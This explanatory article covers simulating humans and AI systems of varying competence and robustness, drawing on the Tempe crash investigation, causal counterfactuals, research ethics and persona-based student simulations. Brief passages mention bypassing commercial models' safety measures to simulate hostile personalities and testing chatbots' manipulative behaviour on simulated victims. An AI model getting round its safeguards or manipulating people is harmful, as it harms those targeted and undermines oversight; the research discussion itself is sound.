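# Varying human competence and AI robustness in simulation

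## What it means to change a simulated human or AI system

Varying human competence and AI robustness in simulation is a method for studying how people and AI systems perform together under bad conditions. The researcher puts a simulated human into a test, changes how capable it is or how dependable the AI system is, and compares the outcomes. A simulated human is a computer model that acts in a person's place. It can be as simple as an equation for reaction time or as elaborate as a language model (an AI system that produces text) playing a role. Researchers mostly use the method when the conditions they want to study are too dangerous or too rare to set up with real people.

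The investigation of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 included such a comparison. A test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, controlled by an automated driving system, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but a television show was streaming on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) worked out what an attentive operator could have done in her place. Its investigators kept the road, the lighting, the car's speed and the pedestrian's path the same, and changed where the operator was looking. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact,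 and from then on a driver scanning the road normally would have had the pedestrian in view. Stopping the car would have taken 2.1 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, compared with about 1 second for the actual operator.

Engineers also replayed the crash with a different AI system. Uber ran its September 2018 software through the recorded circumstances, and the newer version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, braked and avoided her. Volvo, which had built the car, simulated its own emergency braking, a feature that switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In 20 simulations with different walking speeds and angles for the pedestrian, the car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in three. Both companies had a stake in the results, and Volvo's model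 assumed perfect sensors. However, in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom, a standard car of that model also either avoided a crash dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

### Competence and robustness

Competence is how well a person or system does a task under ordinary conditions. Robustness is how well that performance holds up under faults, delays, odd inputs or hostile users.

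The Tempe operator was competent by Uber's records. She had finished a three-week training course, completed that route 73 times in autonomous mode and earned a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. Her attention lapsed while she was supervising an automated system that rarely needed help, a condition that ordinary driving does not involve. The NTSB calls the lapse automation complacency and cites research in which people are worse at detecting a system's failures the less often it fails.

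*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the robustness of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. Each agent attempts a set of tasks normally, then again while some of the tools fail. Its robustness is its accuracy under faults divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. In a hypothetical example, one agent solves 90% of its tasks normally and 54% when tools fail, a ratio of 0.6, while another solves 60% normally and 57% when tools fail, a ratio of 0.95. The second agent is less competent under normal conditions, but it is more robust and solves more tasks when tools fail. An agent that solves 10% of its tasks with or without faults also scores 1, so the ratio means little without the ordinary accuracy.

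Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Most scored close to the ceiling when tools failed or data formats changed, but the models differed much more when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Because a system can be robust to tool failures but fragile to rewording, researchers testing robustness have to name the condition they vary.

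### Three kinds of simulated human

The simplest simulated human is a set of equations that turn what a person perceives into what the person does. *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018) describes drivers who become distracted at random, at a fixed rate for each stretch of road, and then drive wrongly for a while. A researcher can make a driver less competent by raising the rate of distraction or lengthening the reaction time, without changing anything else in the model. This simplicity makes the model less realistic. A fixed rate makes an error equally likely everywhere on the trip, whereas real crashes cluster at certain places and in certain traffic, as the paper points out.

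Another kind of simulated human is an agent that learns the task from examples. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) wanted to find out which explanations of an AI model's output would help people without running a human study for every candidate. They trained a separate machine-learning model to answer the question a participant would face, using the information the participant would see, such as a loan applicant's data and an explanation of which features mattered. They then measured its accuracy on new examples. Researchers vary this kind of agent by changing the information it receives. Where the agent did much better with one explanation than with another, so did real people in the studies they compared. But its accuracy does not predict any person's score. Chen and colleagues intend it to narrow the options before a human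 study. It has no cognitive biases and would be a poor stand-in for a tired or gullible user.

The most flexible kind of simulated human is a language model following a persona prompt, the text that tells it whom to play. When it also has the traits, memory and role of a particular person or type of person, researchers often call it a human digital twin. *AI Automatons* (Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI systems that imitate people, sorts them by whom they imitate, which characteristics they copy and how faithfully. Its examples range from simulations of 1,052 real individuals to an invented law office with a receptionist, a lawyer, a secretary and a boss. *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes passing states, such as momentary frustration, from lasting traits, such as a general readiness to trust automation, and a researcher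 can write either into a twin.

A researcher can change almost anything about a persona that can be put into words, such as training, age, mood, or what the person remembers of the last hour. It is harder to know whether only that thing has changed. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026) makes the general point that the "black-box" nature of these models hides how inputs to a simulation turn into outputs. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe a more specific problem in *The Illusion of Intervention*. A short prompt such as "you are a 30-year-old man" defines a range of possible men, and the model fills in the rest as the conversation goes along.

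The AI system is easier to alter than the simulated human because it is already software. A researcher can swap in another version, as Uber did, or switch a component on, as Volvo did. A researcher can also inject faults at a chosen rate, as Rabanser and colleagues did with a probability of 0.2.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

The question "Would an attentive operator have prevented the crash?" can be about how often attentive operators avoid crashes of this sort, or about whether that particular operator would have prevented this crash if attentive that night. The computer scientist Judea Pearl put these two questions on separate levels of a hierarchy, which *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) sets out formally.

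Association, the lowest level of the hierarchy, is a pattern in data that nobody has interfered with. For example, operators who look at their phones may crash more often, but perhaps they also work later shifts. Intervention, the next level, means setting one variable to a chosen value while leaving its other causes alone, and observing what happens. Pearl writes this as $do(X = x)$. The highest level is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in a particular case had one thing been different. Unlike an intervention, which produces new cases, a counterfactual takes a case that has already happened and keeps everything about it except the change and its consequences.

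To answer a counterfactual question one needs a model in which every variable is a function of its causes plus a noise term, the noise standing for all that the model leaves out. Suppose a driver's response time in seconds is

$$R = 0.5 + D + U$$

where $D$ is 1 for a distracted driver and 0 for an attentive one, and $U$ is any further delay from tiredness, glare and so on. Let $U$ be 0, 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 with equal chances, and let the driver crash if $R$ exceeds 1.8. (The numbers are invented.) An intervention that makes every driver attentive gives response times of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds, so a quarter of them crash. Make every driver distracted and three quarters crash.

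Now take one driver who was distracted, responded after 3.0 seconds and crashed. Pearl's procedure for the counterfactual has three steps:

1. *Abduction* infers the noise from what happened. Since 3.0 = 0.5 + 1 + $U$, the further delay must have been 1.5 seconds.
2. *Action* changes the one variable in question, here by setting $D$ to 0.
3. *Prediction* runs the model again with the inferred noise. The response time comes out at 2.0 seconds, which is still more than 1.8.

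Attention prevents most crashes in this model but would not have prevented this one. If the driver had responded after 2.5 seconds, the same steps would give 1.5 seconds and no crash.

The result depends on a modeling assumption that no number of fresh runs can test. A rival model could draw the delays for a distracted driver and an attentive one separately, from the same four values, and it would produce the same crash rates, a quarter and three quarters. Under that model, however, the 3.0-second crash gives no information about how slow the driver would have been when attentive, and the chance that the driver would still have crashed if attentive is only one in four. Ravfogel and colleagues make the general point that two models can predict the same outcome for every intervention and still imply different counterfactuals.

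Uber's replay of the Tempe crash combined the recorded pedestrian positions with new software, so it comes close to a counterfactual. Volvo's twenty variations vary the pedestrian's path, so their result of 17 out of 20 is closer to a crash rate under an intervention.

The difference between the two questions is easy to miss with language models. A language model picks each word at random from a set of probabilities, so the same persona with the same prompt produces a different conversation on every run. A researcher who runs a persona 500 times with a reliable assistant and 500 times with an unreliable one, then compares the averages, measures the average effect of an intervention. Most language-model studies called "counterfactual" seem to be of this type. Ravfogel and colleagues observe that the field uses Pearl's terms casually, especially when discussing counterfactuals.

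They also show what replaying a text under a changed model would require. In their version, the model adds a random number to the score of every candidate word and picks the word with the highest total. From a finished text, they infer random numbers that could have produced it, alter the model, and generate the text again with the same numbers. When they tried this on two language models, edits meant to be narrow had wider effects. For instance, a change that concerned gender also altered unrelated sentences. Their way of adding the random numbers is one of several, and they defend it as simple and long used in research on human choice. The recovered numbers represent randomness in word choice, not a person's tiredness or bad eyesight. Even a perfect replay would show how the language model behaves, and would apply to people only so far as the model resembles them.

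### Averages and validity

Since most tests compare averages, their usual notation comes from the potential outcomes framework, which Lin and colleagues take from Rubin (1974). Write $Y(1)$ for the outcome a person would have under the changed condition and $Y(0)$ for the outcome the same person would have without the change. The average treatment effect is the mean difference across the population:

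$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\,Y(1) - Y(0)\,]$$

Writers in this tradition often call $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ counterfactual outcomes, which is one source of the confusion over the word "counterfactual". In the driver example, $Y$ is 1 for a crash and 0 for no crash, and the change is from distraction to attention, so the average effect is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. In the original model, with its single delay, attention prevents a crash for half of the drivers and makes no difference to the other half, who would have crashed either way or not at all.

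In a trial with real people, each participant's outcome is observed under only one condition, and random assignment makes the groups comparable. In an equation-based simulation, the researcher can observe both outcomes by running the same driver with the same noise under each condition. Language-model personas may not offer this advantage, because changing the condition may also change who the model is playing, an error called user drift. A comparison has internal validity if the intended change caused the difference between conditions, and external validity if the result holds for real people and real use.

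### Where the practice came from

The practice began in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and especially in driving research. Some of that work still puts real people in simulators and varies their circumstances. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), for example, had people read a book while the car drove itself, and gave them 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds' warning before they had to take over. Researchers also built models of drivers. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) cites a mathematical model of steering and a model of driver behaviour inside a cognitive architecture, a general computer model of human thinking. Other researchers took real crashes and asked what a different driver or car would have done. Bärgman and colleagues' "what-if" simulations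 of where drivers look, cited in *Modeling Lead-vehicle Kinematics For Rear-end Crash Scenario Generation* (2023), used recorded crashes and near-crashes. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) keeps one vehicle on its set path while the automated car responds.

Language-model personas came from social science. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) cites forerunners including Argyle and colleagues (2023), who used language models to simulate samples of survey respondents, and Aher and colleagues (2023), who used them to replicate studies on human subjects. By 2026, Ashokkumar and colleagues had reported in *Nature* that language models can predict the results of social science experiments.

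DARPA, the research agency of the US military, combined the two lines of research in a programme called Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams (EMHAT). According to DARPA's *EMHAT* page, researchers use generative AI to build varied digital twins of human teammates and have them work with AI systems on tasks that mimic real operations. They then assess how much of the task the team completes relative to a baseline, and how the AI system adapts to what the simulated humans do. Nguyen and colleagues, whose paper shares the programme's name, proposed varying the twin's readiness to trust and the AI system's transparency and competence at the same time.

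## When a test cannot be run on real people

A simulated result is only useful if it matches what real people do, which has to be checked, so a researcher should first make sure that the test really is impossible with people. Some tests would be unethical because they would deceive, impair or seriously harm participants, or involve people who cannot consent. Others are acceptable in principle but impractical. The event may be too rare, the cost too high or the AI system not yet built, or the test may require a trait, such as a trusting nature, that researchers cannot assign to volunteers.

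A good way to decide whether volunteers can answer a question is to identify the feature that makes the test impossible, remove it, and check whether the test can still answer the question. For example, testing whether people who supervise a self-driving car stop watching the road requires a long, dull drive but no real pedestrian, so volunteers can do it in a driving simulator. Measuring how often such lapses kill somebody requires real traffic and an enormous number of trips, which volunteers in a laboratory can't provide.

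### What research ethics rules out

In the United States, the principles for research with people come from the Belmont Report, which a national commission wrote in 1979. They are respect for people's own decisions, an obligation to do good and avoid harm, and a fair sharing of the burdens of research. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes the report online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The Common Rule, the federal regulation on research with human subjects, refers to these principles and requires an ethics committee, called an institutional review board, to approve most studies before they start. Its current text is in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018).

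The Belmont Report allows some risk, but it holds that inhumane treatment is never justified, that researchers should reduce risks to those the study needs, and that they should ask whether the study needs human subjects at all. This last point is the report's most direct support for simulation. The Common Rule's benchmark is "minimal risk", meaning harm or discomfort no greater than people meet in daily life or in routine examinations. An hour in a driving simulator would normally meet that benchmark, but sending a distracted operator down a public road at night would not, and it would also endanger pedestrians who never agreed to take part.

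Whether researchers can justify deliberately impairing people depends partly on how severe the impairment is. The commission wanted review committees to be "extraordinarily insistent" on the justification for any study that carries a significant risk of serious impairment. Mild and temporary impairment is easier to defend. Researchers give healthy volunteers alcohol, or keep them awake overnight, before a session in a driving simulator, but they could not let those volunteers supervise a real surgical robot in that state.

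Tests of unreliable AI often depend on deception, because people behave differently when they know that an assistant will mislead them. The commission accepted incomplete disclosure on three conditions: the study cannot work without it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and the researchers have a plan to explain everything afterwards where appropriate. They must also answer direct questions truthfully. A study that hides the error rate of a puzzle assistant can meet these conditions, but one that hides the error rate of a tool recommending drug doses for real patients cannot, because the undisclosed risk is serious.

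People who cannot give full consent, such as young children or adults with severe dementia, may also take part in research. The commission required researchers to let them choose as far as they are able, and to get permission from someone who understands their situation and can withdraw them. It also wanted researchers to turn first to less burdened groups when a study involves risk and offers no treatment, unless the study concerns a condition specific to the more burdened group. A test of whether a manipulative chatbot can exploit people with dementia falls under that exception, since testing anyone else would not answer the question. Even so, a committee would have good reason to refuse it, because whenever the chatbot succeeds, a participant has been exploited. Tests on people in mental distress raise the same problem.

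JD Supra's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP* explains that the Common Rule does not cover research that has no federal support and falls outside the rules of the Food and Drug Administration, though state law and the policies of the researcher's institution still apply. A company may therefore be legally free to run a test on its customers that a university could not run on volunteers, but the ethical reasons against the test are the same.

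A study that uses simulation can still fall under the rules for research on human subjects. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual, which excludes an invented persona. But the definition also covers living people whose identifiable private information researchers use or generate. On a plain reading, the rule therefore applies to a study that builds a human digital twin from a named patient's medical records. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that advances in AI and the large amount of health data patients now produce have raised new questions about whether the rule protects people well enough.

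### Rare events and the 3/n rule

A test can be harmless and still need more trials than anyone can run. Suppose each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

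$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A researcher therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that failures happen less than once in 10,000 trials. One failure raises the number to about 47,000. Even if nothing went wrong on any of the Tempe operator's 73 earlier trips, they would show only that the failure rate was below about 4% per trip.

Comparing two conditions takes many more trials than bounding one rate. If a reliable AI system leads to one accident in 10,000 trials and an unreliable one to two, the standard sample-size formula calls for roughly 235,000 trials in each condition. (This assumes an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.)

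Whether a study can reach such numbers depends on the task. Thirty thousand ten-minute puzzles take 5,000 hours, which is expensive but possible with online volunteers. The same number of one-hour drives on a single simulator would take about 15 working years.

The trials also have to be independent. If 100 volunteers each complete 300 trials, the 30,000 trials are not independent, because a careless volunteer is careless in all 300. With a correlation of only 0.01 between trials by the same person, they carry about as much information as 7,500 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,500. Likewise, 30,000 conversations with one persona, all produced by one model, can't be treated as a sample of 30,000 people.

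One shortcut is to make the rare event common, for instance by having the AI system fail once in ten trials. This works when rarity doesn't affect how the person behaves. In supervision it usually does, because people become complacent when faults are rare, as the NTSB described in the Tempe case. Volunteers who see a fault every few minutes stay alert, so their results would make real operators look better than they are.

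A simulation can run 30,000 trials overnight, but the 3/n bound applies only to the simulated humans. If real operators sometimes faint at the wheel and the model doesn't include fainting, no number of runs will produce it.

### Traits that nobody can assign

Personality and skill pose a different problem, because a researcher can measure how trusting or experienced a volunteer is but cannot assign these traits at random. Trusting volunteers may also be younger, less experienced or more tired than the rest, and any of these differences could explain how they behave.

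Comparing volunteers who differ in trust can make trust seem to matter when it has no effect. Suppose novices accept 50% of an AI system's wrong answers and experienced users accept 10%, whatever their level of trust. If three quarters of the high-trust group are novices, but only one quarter of the low-trust group, the first group will accept 40% of wrong answers on average and the second 20%. Trust would seem to double the error rate, even though the difference comes entirely from experience. A researcher who recorded experience could correct for it, but not for a difference that nobody recorded.

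Researchers often want to know how an assistant affects people with a certain trait, rather than what the trait itself does. To test whether an unreliable assistant does more damage among trusting people, they can measure people's trust, group them by it, and randomly give half of each group a reliable assistant and half an unreliable one. This gives a sound causal estimate of the assistant's effect in each group, but it does not show that trust, rather than something that goes with trust, explains why the effects differ. Researchers can also assign some things that resemble traits, such as an hour of training, time pressure or a warning about the system's errors, though not ten years of professional experience.

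In a simulation, researchers can assign all the traits of the simulated people. Nguyen and colleagues point out that age, culture and personality are hard to control in laboratory studies of trust, and they plan to set openness, agreeableness and readiness to trust AI to high or low in their digital twins. *TanksWorld* (2020), which presents a simulated tank battle for AI safety research, describes training models to copy human players and putting the copies on an AI system's team, so that the system has human-like partners of varying skill. However, skill may still be tied to other traits in these copies. If the better players were also more aggressive, replacing a copy of a weak player with a copy of a strong one changes both skill and aggression.

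### Disruptive personalities

Nguyen and colleagues want to know how a toxic or extreme personality affects trust in a team that includes an AI system, but neither real people nor simulations work well for this. Studying such people in real teams is practically and ethically difficult. An actor could play the part, but the other members would still have to put up with the abuse, and the actor's trust in the AI system would be feigned.

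Simulated teammates have the opposite fault of being too pleasant. Nguyen and colleagues had five language models write the conversations of a team on a mission, using prompts at three levels of detail, with 20 runs at each level. They compared the results with the chat log of a real team that had done well. All five models produced text that was more positive than the real conversation, and appeals against authority were rare. The researchers add that commercial providers' safety measures make extreme personalities hard to simulate, even for research. These measures can be bypassed, but the researchers consider doing so an ethical problem in its own right.

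The experiment supports only part of this argument. None of the prompts described a personality, so the models were agreeable by default but might have played a bully if prompted to. The comparison also rests on a single successful mission, in which the real players had little reason to quarrel. The models were small ones from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. A researcher who needs a hostile teammate should prompt a model to be hostile and measure how hostile it is before concluding that models can't play the role.

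### Milder tests with real people

Many tests that sound impossible have a milder form that volunteers can take part in. The Common Rule has an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions". According to MRDC's *Exemptions 45 CFR 46 104*, a guide from the US Army's medical research command, these must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a lasting bad effect. The researcher must also have no reason to think that participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. The guide's examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles under different noise conditions. SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017), from the federal advisory committee on human research, justifies the exemption on the grounds that review by an ethics committee adds little protection when the risk is low and people have agreed beforehand.

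A puzzle game with an unreliable AI helper could fit this description. If the researcher hides the unreliability, the exemption applies only when participants have agreed in advance to be misled or kept unaware, according to the wording that the Social Security Administration reproduces. Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions* explains that the exemption does not apply when someone else has to make decisions for the participant. An exempt study may still require other paperwork. In 2026, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted the Common Rule's definition of "intervention", which includes manipulating a person's environment for research. More NIH-funded studies must now register and report their results, according to SRA International's *NIH Clinical Trial Reforms and the Evolving Research Transparency Landscape* (2026).

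Laboratory simulators, which put real people in simulated danger, are suited to studying attention, reaction time and workload. But volunteers know they cannot die, and a session of an hour or two does not reproduce months of uneventful supervision.

When an AI system does not exist yet, a hidden person can play its part. In this method, called "Wizard of Oz", participants believe they are typing to a machine, but someone in another room answers. This lets researchers study how people would treat a more capable assistant. However, the hidden person cannot read a thousand pages in a second and makes different mistakes than a machine would. The method also deceives participants, so studies that use it must meet the conditions for research involving deception.

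The closest substitute for most tests in this field is probably to have real people do a harmless task with a deliberately unreliable AI. The researcher can set the exact error rate, assign it at random and observe how people respond. The drawback is that the stakes are low, since someone who accepts a wrong answer in a quiz might well double-check a drug dose.

Records of past incidents describe rare events that have already happened, with real stakes. If the records do not identify anyone, research on them is outside the Common rule, as the Congressional Research Service notes. But records show associations, not the effects of an intervention, and they usually leave out the occasions when the same lapse did no harm. For example, it is hard to judge the risk of distraction from twenty crashes with distracted operators without knowing how many distracted operators did not crash.

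| Test that sounds impossible | Milder form with real people | What the milder form leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A distracted operator faces a real collision | Volunteers in a simulator read while the car drives, then take over | Fear, and months of routine |
| A nurse follows an AI system's wrong dose | Nurses review invented charts with an assistant that errs at a set rate | Ward pressure and a real patient |
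| A chatbot tricks older people out of their savings | Older adults who agreed to be misled play an investment game with play money | People who cannot consent, and real loss |
| Staff work with an AI system that nobody has built | A hidden expert answers in its place | Speed and skill beyond a person's |

The right-hand column shows what is left for simulation, but sometimes simulation cannot supply it either. Nguyen and colleagues expect that some conditions will not carry over to digital twins because they work through emotion or the senses, such as a robot's physical appearance or an emotionally charged breach of trust. Fear in a collision probably would not carry over either.

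### Ethical objections to simulating people

Simulating participants protects them from harm, but it also excludes them from the research. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals for replacing human participants with language models, including three commercial products. Fourteen cited speed as a reason, eight cited cost and eight cited more diverse data. Only six mentioned protecting participants from harm, which is the main reason for simulating dangerous conditions.

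Agnew and colleagues note that language models used in place of human participants invent facts, keep the attitudes of the period they were trained on, represent minority opinions poorly, and have no reaction times or facial expressions to measure. The researchers grant that these faults weaken the arguments for substitutes based on speed, cost and diversity, but not the argument based on protecting participants. They also grant that better models might remove the faults.

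Its deeper objection is that simulation shifts power from participants to the developer. Real participants can refuse, withdraw, complain or report an unethical study to a regulator, while simulated ones can't. Agnew and colleagues find this especially troubling when the simulated people belong to groups that researchers have exploited or ignored before. Simulating such a group to make up for its absence excludes it again.

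Whether a simulation takes away people's say depends on what it replaces. A company that stops interviewing older customers and questions personas instead has taken away those customers' say. This isn't true of a researcher who simulates an older person falling for a scam, because no real person should have been in that test. But the researcher has still decided what an older person is like, and if the persona is a stereotype, a company may use the results to justify restrictions that real older people would have rejected. Agnew and colleagues propose involving the people concerned in setting the agenda and letting them monitor how their substitutes represent them. This is possible even when the test itself must be simulated, since older people can help choose the scams and correct the personas without being scammed themselves.

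Agnew and colleagues also argue that researchers understand participants partly by imagining themselves in their place. They give the example of an alien that wanders into a laboratory and presses a button on a preference survey. The researcher has a data point but no reason to think it expresses a preference. Language models are less foreign than the alien because they learn from human text, but Agnew and colleagues think researchers can imagine themselves in a model's place only to a very limited extent. Researchers know that a rule-based model is only a model, but they can easily forget this about a language model because it writes fluently.

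Later work mostly responds to this by making weaker claims about what simulation can do. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) accepts language models as a complement to human participants but not as a replacement. *AI Behavioral Science* is more enthusiastic about simulation and counts low cost and low risk among its benefits. It also distinguishes between simulating people, predicting their behaviour and using AI to help run experiments, and holds that each use needs its own kind of validation. On either view, a simulated result can justify taking a precaution or running a study with real people, but it cannot replace evidence about a group that nobody has consulted.

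Another objection is that someone who wants to defraud lonely people could try thousands of messages on realistic simulated victims and keep those that work. Defenders of simulation reply that developers need the same test to find and fix a chatbot's manipulative behaviour before release, and that fraudsters already experiment on real people. The second point is weak, because experimenting on real people is risky when they complain, warn others and call the police. Practising on simulated targets avoids that risk. A more realistic simulation is more useful to both developers and fraudsters. Researchers can limit the damage by publishing how often manipulation succeeded but not the successful messages, and by restricting access to the simulated people.

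## Setting the competence of a simulated person

To compare how novices and experts work with an AI system, a researcher has to make a simulated person worse at a task by a known amount. In a driver model, this can be as simple as setting a longer reaction time. It is much harder with a language model, which has been trained to be broadly capable and give correct answers, and usually knows more than the person it is playing. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call this the competence paradox in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*.

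A model knows how to borrow in subtraction, so when it plays a child who never learned to, it must answer every question without borrowing. Yuan and colleagues set three requirements for doing this convincingly. The simulated person must make the assigned mistake wherever it applies. The mistakes must follow from what the person doesn't know, and stay the same when a question is reworded. The person must perform at their normal level on everything else. A simulated novice who fails at random or at everything doesn't meet these requirements.

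Most of the evidence comes from simulated school pupils, because researchers have large records of real pupils' answers and have studied children's mistakes for decades.

### Persona prompts

The loosest method is to tell the model that it is a novice. This changes the description of the person but not the model's knowledge.

Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared answers produced by this method with about 71,800 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. The pupils' answers covered 750 reading comprehension questions on 156 short texts. Balog and Bakken gave six language models the same texts and questions, with a prompt to answer like a typical 10- or 11-year-old who "may not always answer correctly". Each simulated pupil answered the same questions as one real pupil.

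The real pupils answered 68.7% of the questions correctly on average, and the models answered between 95.6% and 98.5% correctly. Within one family of models, the stronger model was further from the pupils, with Gemini-3.7-Flash averaging 98.5% and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite 97.2%. Writing the prompt in Norwegian made almost no difference.

The models also failed to reproduce the spread of the pupils' scores. Balog and Bakken measured this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and rises as they overlap less. The divergence between two halves of the real pupils was 0.006. Between simulated and real pupils it was 0.634 to 0.773, worse than the 0.518 for random guessing. Random guessing's average score of 0.378 was further from the pupils' average than any model's, but its scores varied and overlapped with those of weaker pupils, whereas nearly all the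 simulated pupils scored close to the maximum.

Stating the target score in the prompt can work for one model and fail for another, so a researcher has to measure its effect on each model. Balog and Bakken told two models that the pupil was a below-average reader who got about two questions in three right. The average score of Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite came within 0.073 of the real average, while that of Llama-3.3-70B hardly changed.

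The model fills in whatever a short prompt leaves out, so a simulated novice nurse may also be younger, more polite or more willing to trust the AI system than an expert one.

### An explicit list of knowledge and mistakes

A researcher can instead write down what the person knows and gets wrong. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) gives the profile of Raphael, a simulated third-grader whom teachers practise with. Raphael knows subtraction facts up to 20 by heart and understands place value, but he can't borrow. In each column he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, so his answer to 325 − 74 is 351 instead of 251. According to the profile, he doesn't notice the mistake, and if a teacher shows him the right method, he goes back to his own on the next problem.

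With a list like this, the researcher can change one item, such as the ability to borrow, and leave the rest alone. But no list is complete, and the model fills the gaps from its own knowledge. Raphael's profile also includes stock replies to teachers who try to correct him, so a researcher who deletes the misconception must also delete those replies, which changes how stubborn Raphael seems.

Yuan and colleagues want researchers to publish such a description for every simulated student. They call it an Epistemic State Specification. It sets out what the simulated person knows and can use at a given moment, where the mistakes come from, and how this changes over time, if at all. The specification has five levels:

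- **E0, unspecified.** The researcher does not define the person's knowledge. A bare persona prompt belongs here.
- **E1, static bounded.** The person has a fixed set of skills or errors. In GPTeach, which trains teaching assistants, a simulated student might be confused about where a variable applies in a program.
- **E2, curriculum-indexed.** The person's knowledge changes with an outside measure of progress. Agent4Edu tracks each learner's proficiency separately from the language model and includes a forgetting curve.
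- **E3, misconception-structured.** Explicit misconceptions produce the errors. Generative Students lists which concepts a student has mastered, which are unknown and which the student confuses with each other.
- **E4, calibrated or learned.** The researcher fits both the person's knowledge and the way it changes to data from real learners.

A reporting card lists checks for each level. At E1, for example, the researcher must name the missing skills and show what enforces the limit. At E3, the same misconception must produce similar errors on equivalent problems.

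The levels work less well as a cumulative scale. According to the card, a system must pass every check up to the level it claims, and E2 requires a rule for updating the person's knowledge. Yuan and colleagues place Generative Students at E3, but the profile they describe is fixed and would fail at E2. A researcher comparing novices with experts usually wants fixed profiles anyway, because a novice who learns during the test is no longer a novice. It makes more sense to treat the levels as separate questions about how the simulation works. The proposal is also theoretical, and Yuan and colleagues did not test whether simulations at higher levels are more realistic.

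### Competence leakage

A model may not follow even a detailed profile. Xu and colleagues studied competence leakage, in which a simulated person shows knowledge or reasoning that the profile rules out. They used 130 conversations between human teachers and simulated pupils, with 3,339 pupil replies. The conversations covered first-grade addition, third-grade subtraction and a fifth-grade science task about identifying a white powder. Human annotators had marked 488 violations of the profiles.

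Xu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. In knowledge leakage, the simulated pupil uses a skill it should lack. When asked how many apples would be left if someone took 30 from 325, Raphael correctly answered 295, but his own method gives 315. In metacognition leakage, the pupil shows an awareness it should lack, as when Raphael said that he had probably gone wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger each time. Knowledge leakage made up 66.9% of violations in subtraction, 55.4% in science and 36.5% in addition. Metacognition leakage made up 7.7% to 12.4%. For addition, the two kinds together made up less than half of violations, and the rest included pupils' failures at things they were supposed to know.

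Xu and colleagues chose the 130 conversations because each contained at least one violation, so these figures don't measure how often a simulated pupil leaks in an ordinary conversation.

Their second experiment tested whether known leaks happen again. They took moments at which a simulated pupil run on GPT-5.3-chat had leaked and put the teacher's question to several models in four ways. In the first three, the model received the question alone, with the earlier conversation pasted into its instructions, or with that conversation replayed turn by turn. In the fourth, it produced all of the pupil's replies from the start, while another model adjusted the teacher's lines to fit. The table gives the share of GPT-5.3-chat's replies that violated the pupil's profile again.

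| Task | Question alone | Conversation in instructions | Conversation replayed | Conversation regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 61.7% | 90.0% | 88.3% | 70.0% |
| Science | 21.6% | 47.1% | 37.3% | 33.3% |

Testing a profile with single questions will therefore probably underestimate leakage in conversation. The regenerated conversations led to fewer violations than the other two kinds, perhaps because the original transcripts already contained replies that pulled the model out of character. The percentages are somewhat uncertain because four language models judged the replies. When people reviewed about 200 replies on which at least three of the models agreed, they reached the same verdict 81% of the time.

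### Stronger models under loose and explicit prompts

Xu and colleagues found that more capable models generally repeated fewer leaks. This seems to contradict Balog and Bakken, whose stronger models were less like real pupils. The difference in prompts probably explains the conflict. A model told only to act like a fifth-grader has to infer which questions a fifth-grader would miss. A stronger model can answer more questions correctly, and the prompt doesn't specify which ones to get wrong. An explicit profile names the mistake, so the model can play the pupil by following instructions, which stronger models tend to do better.

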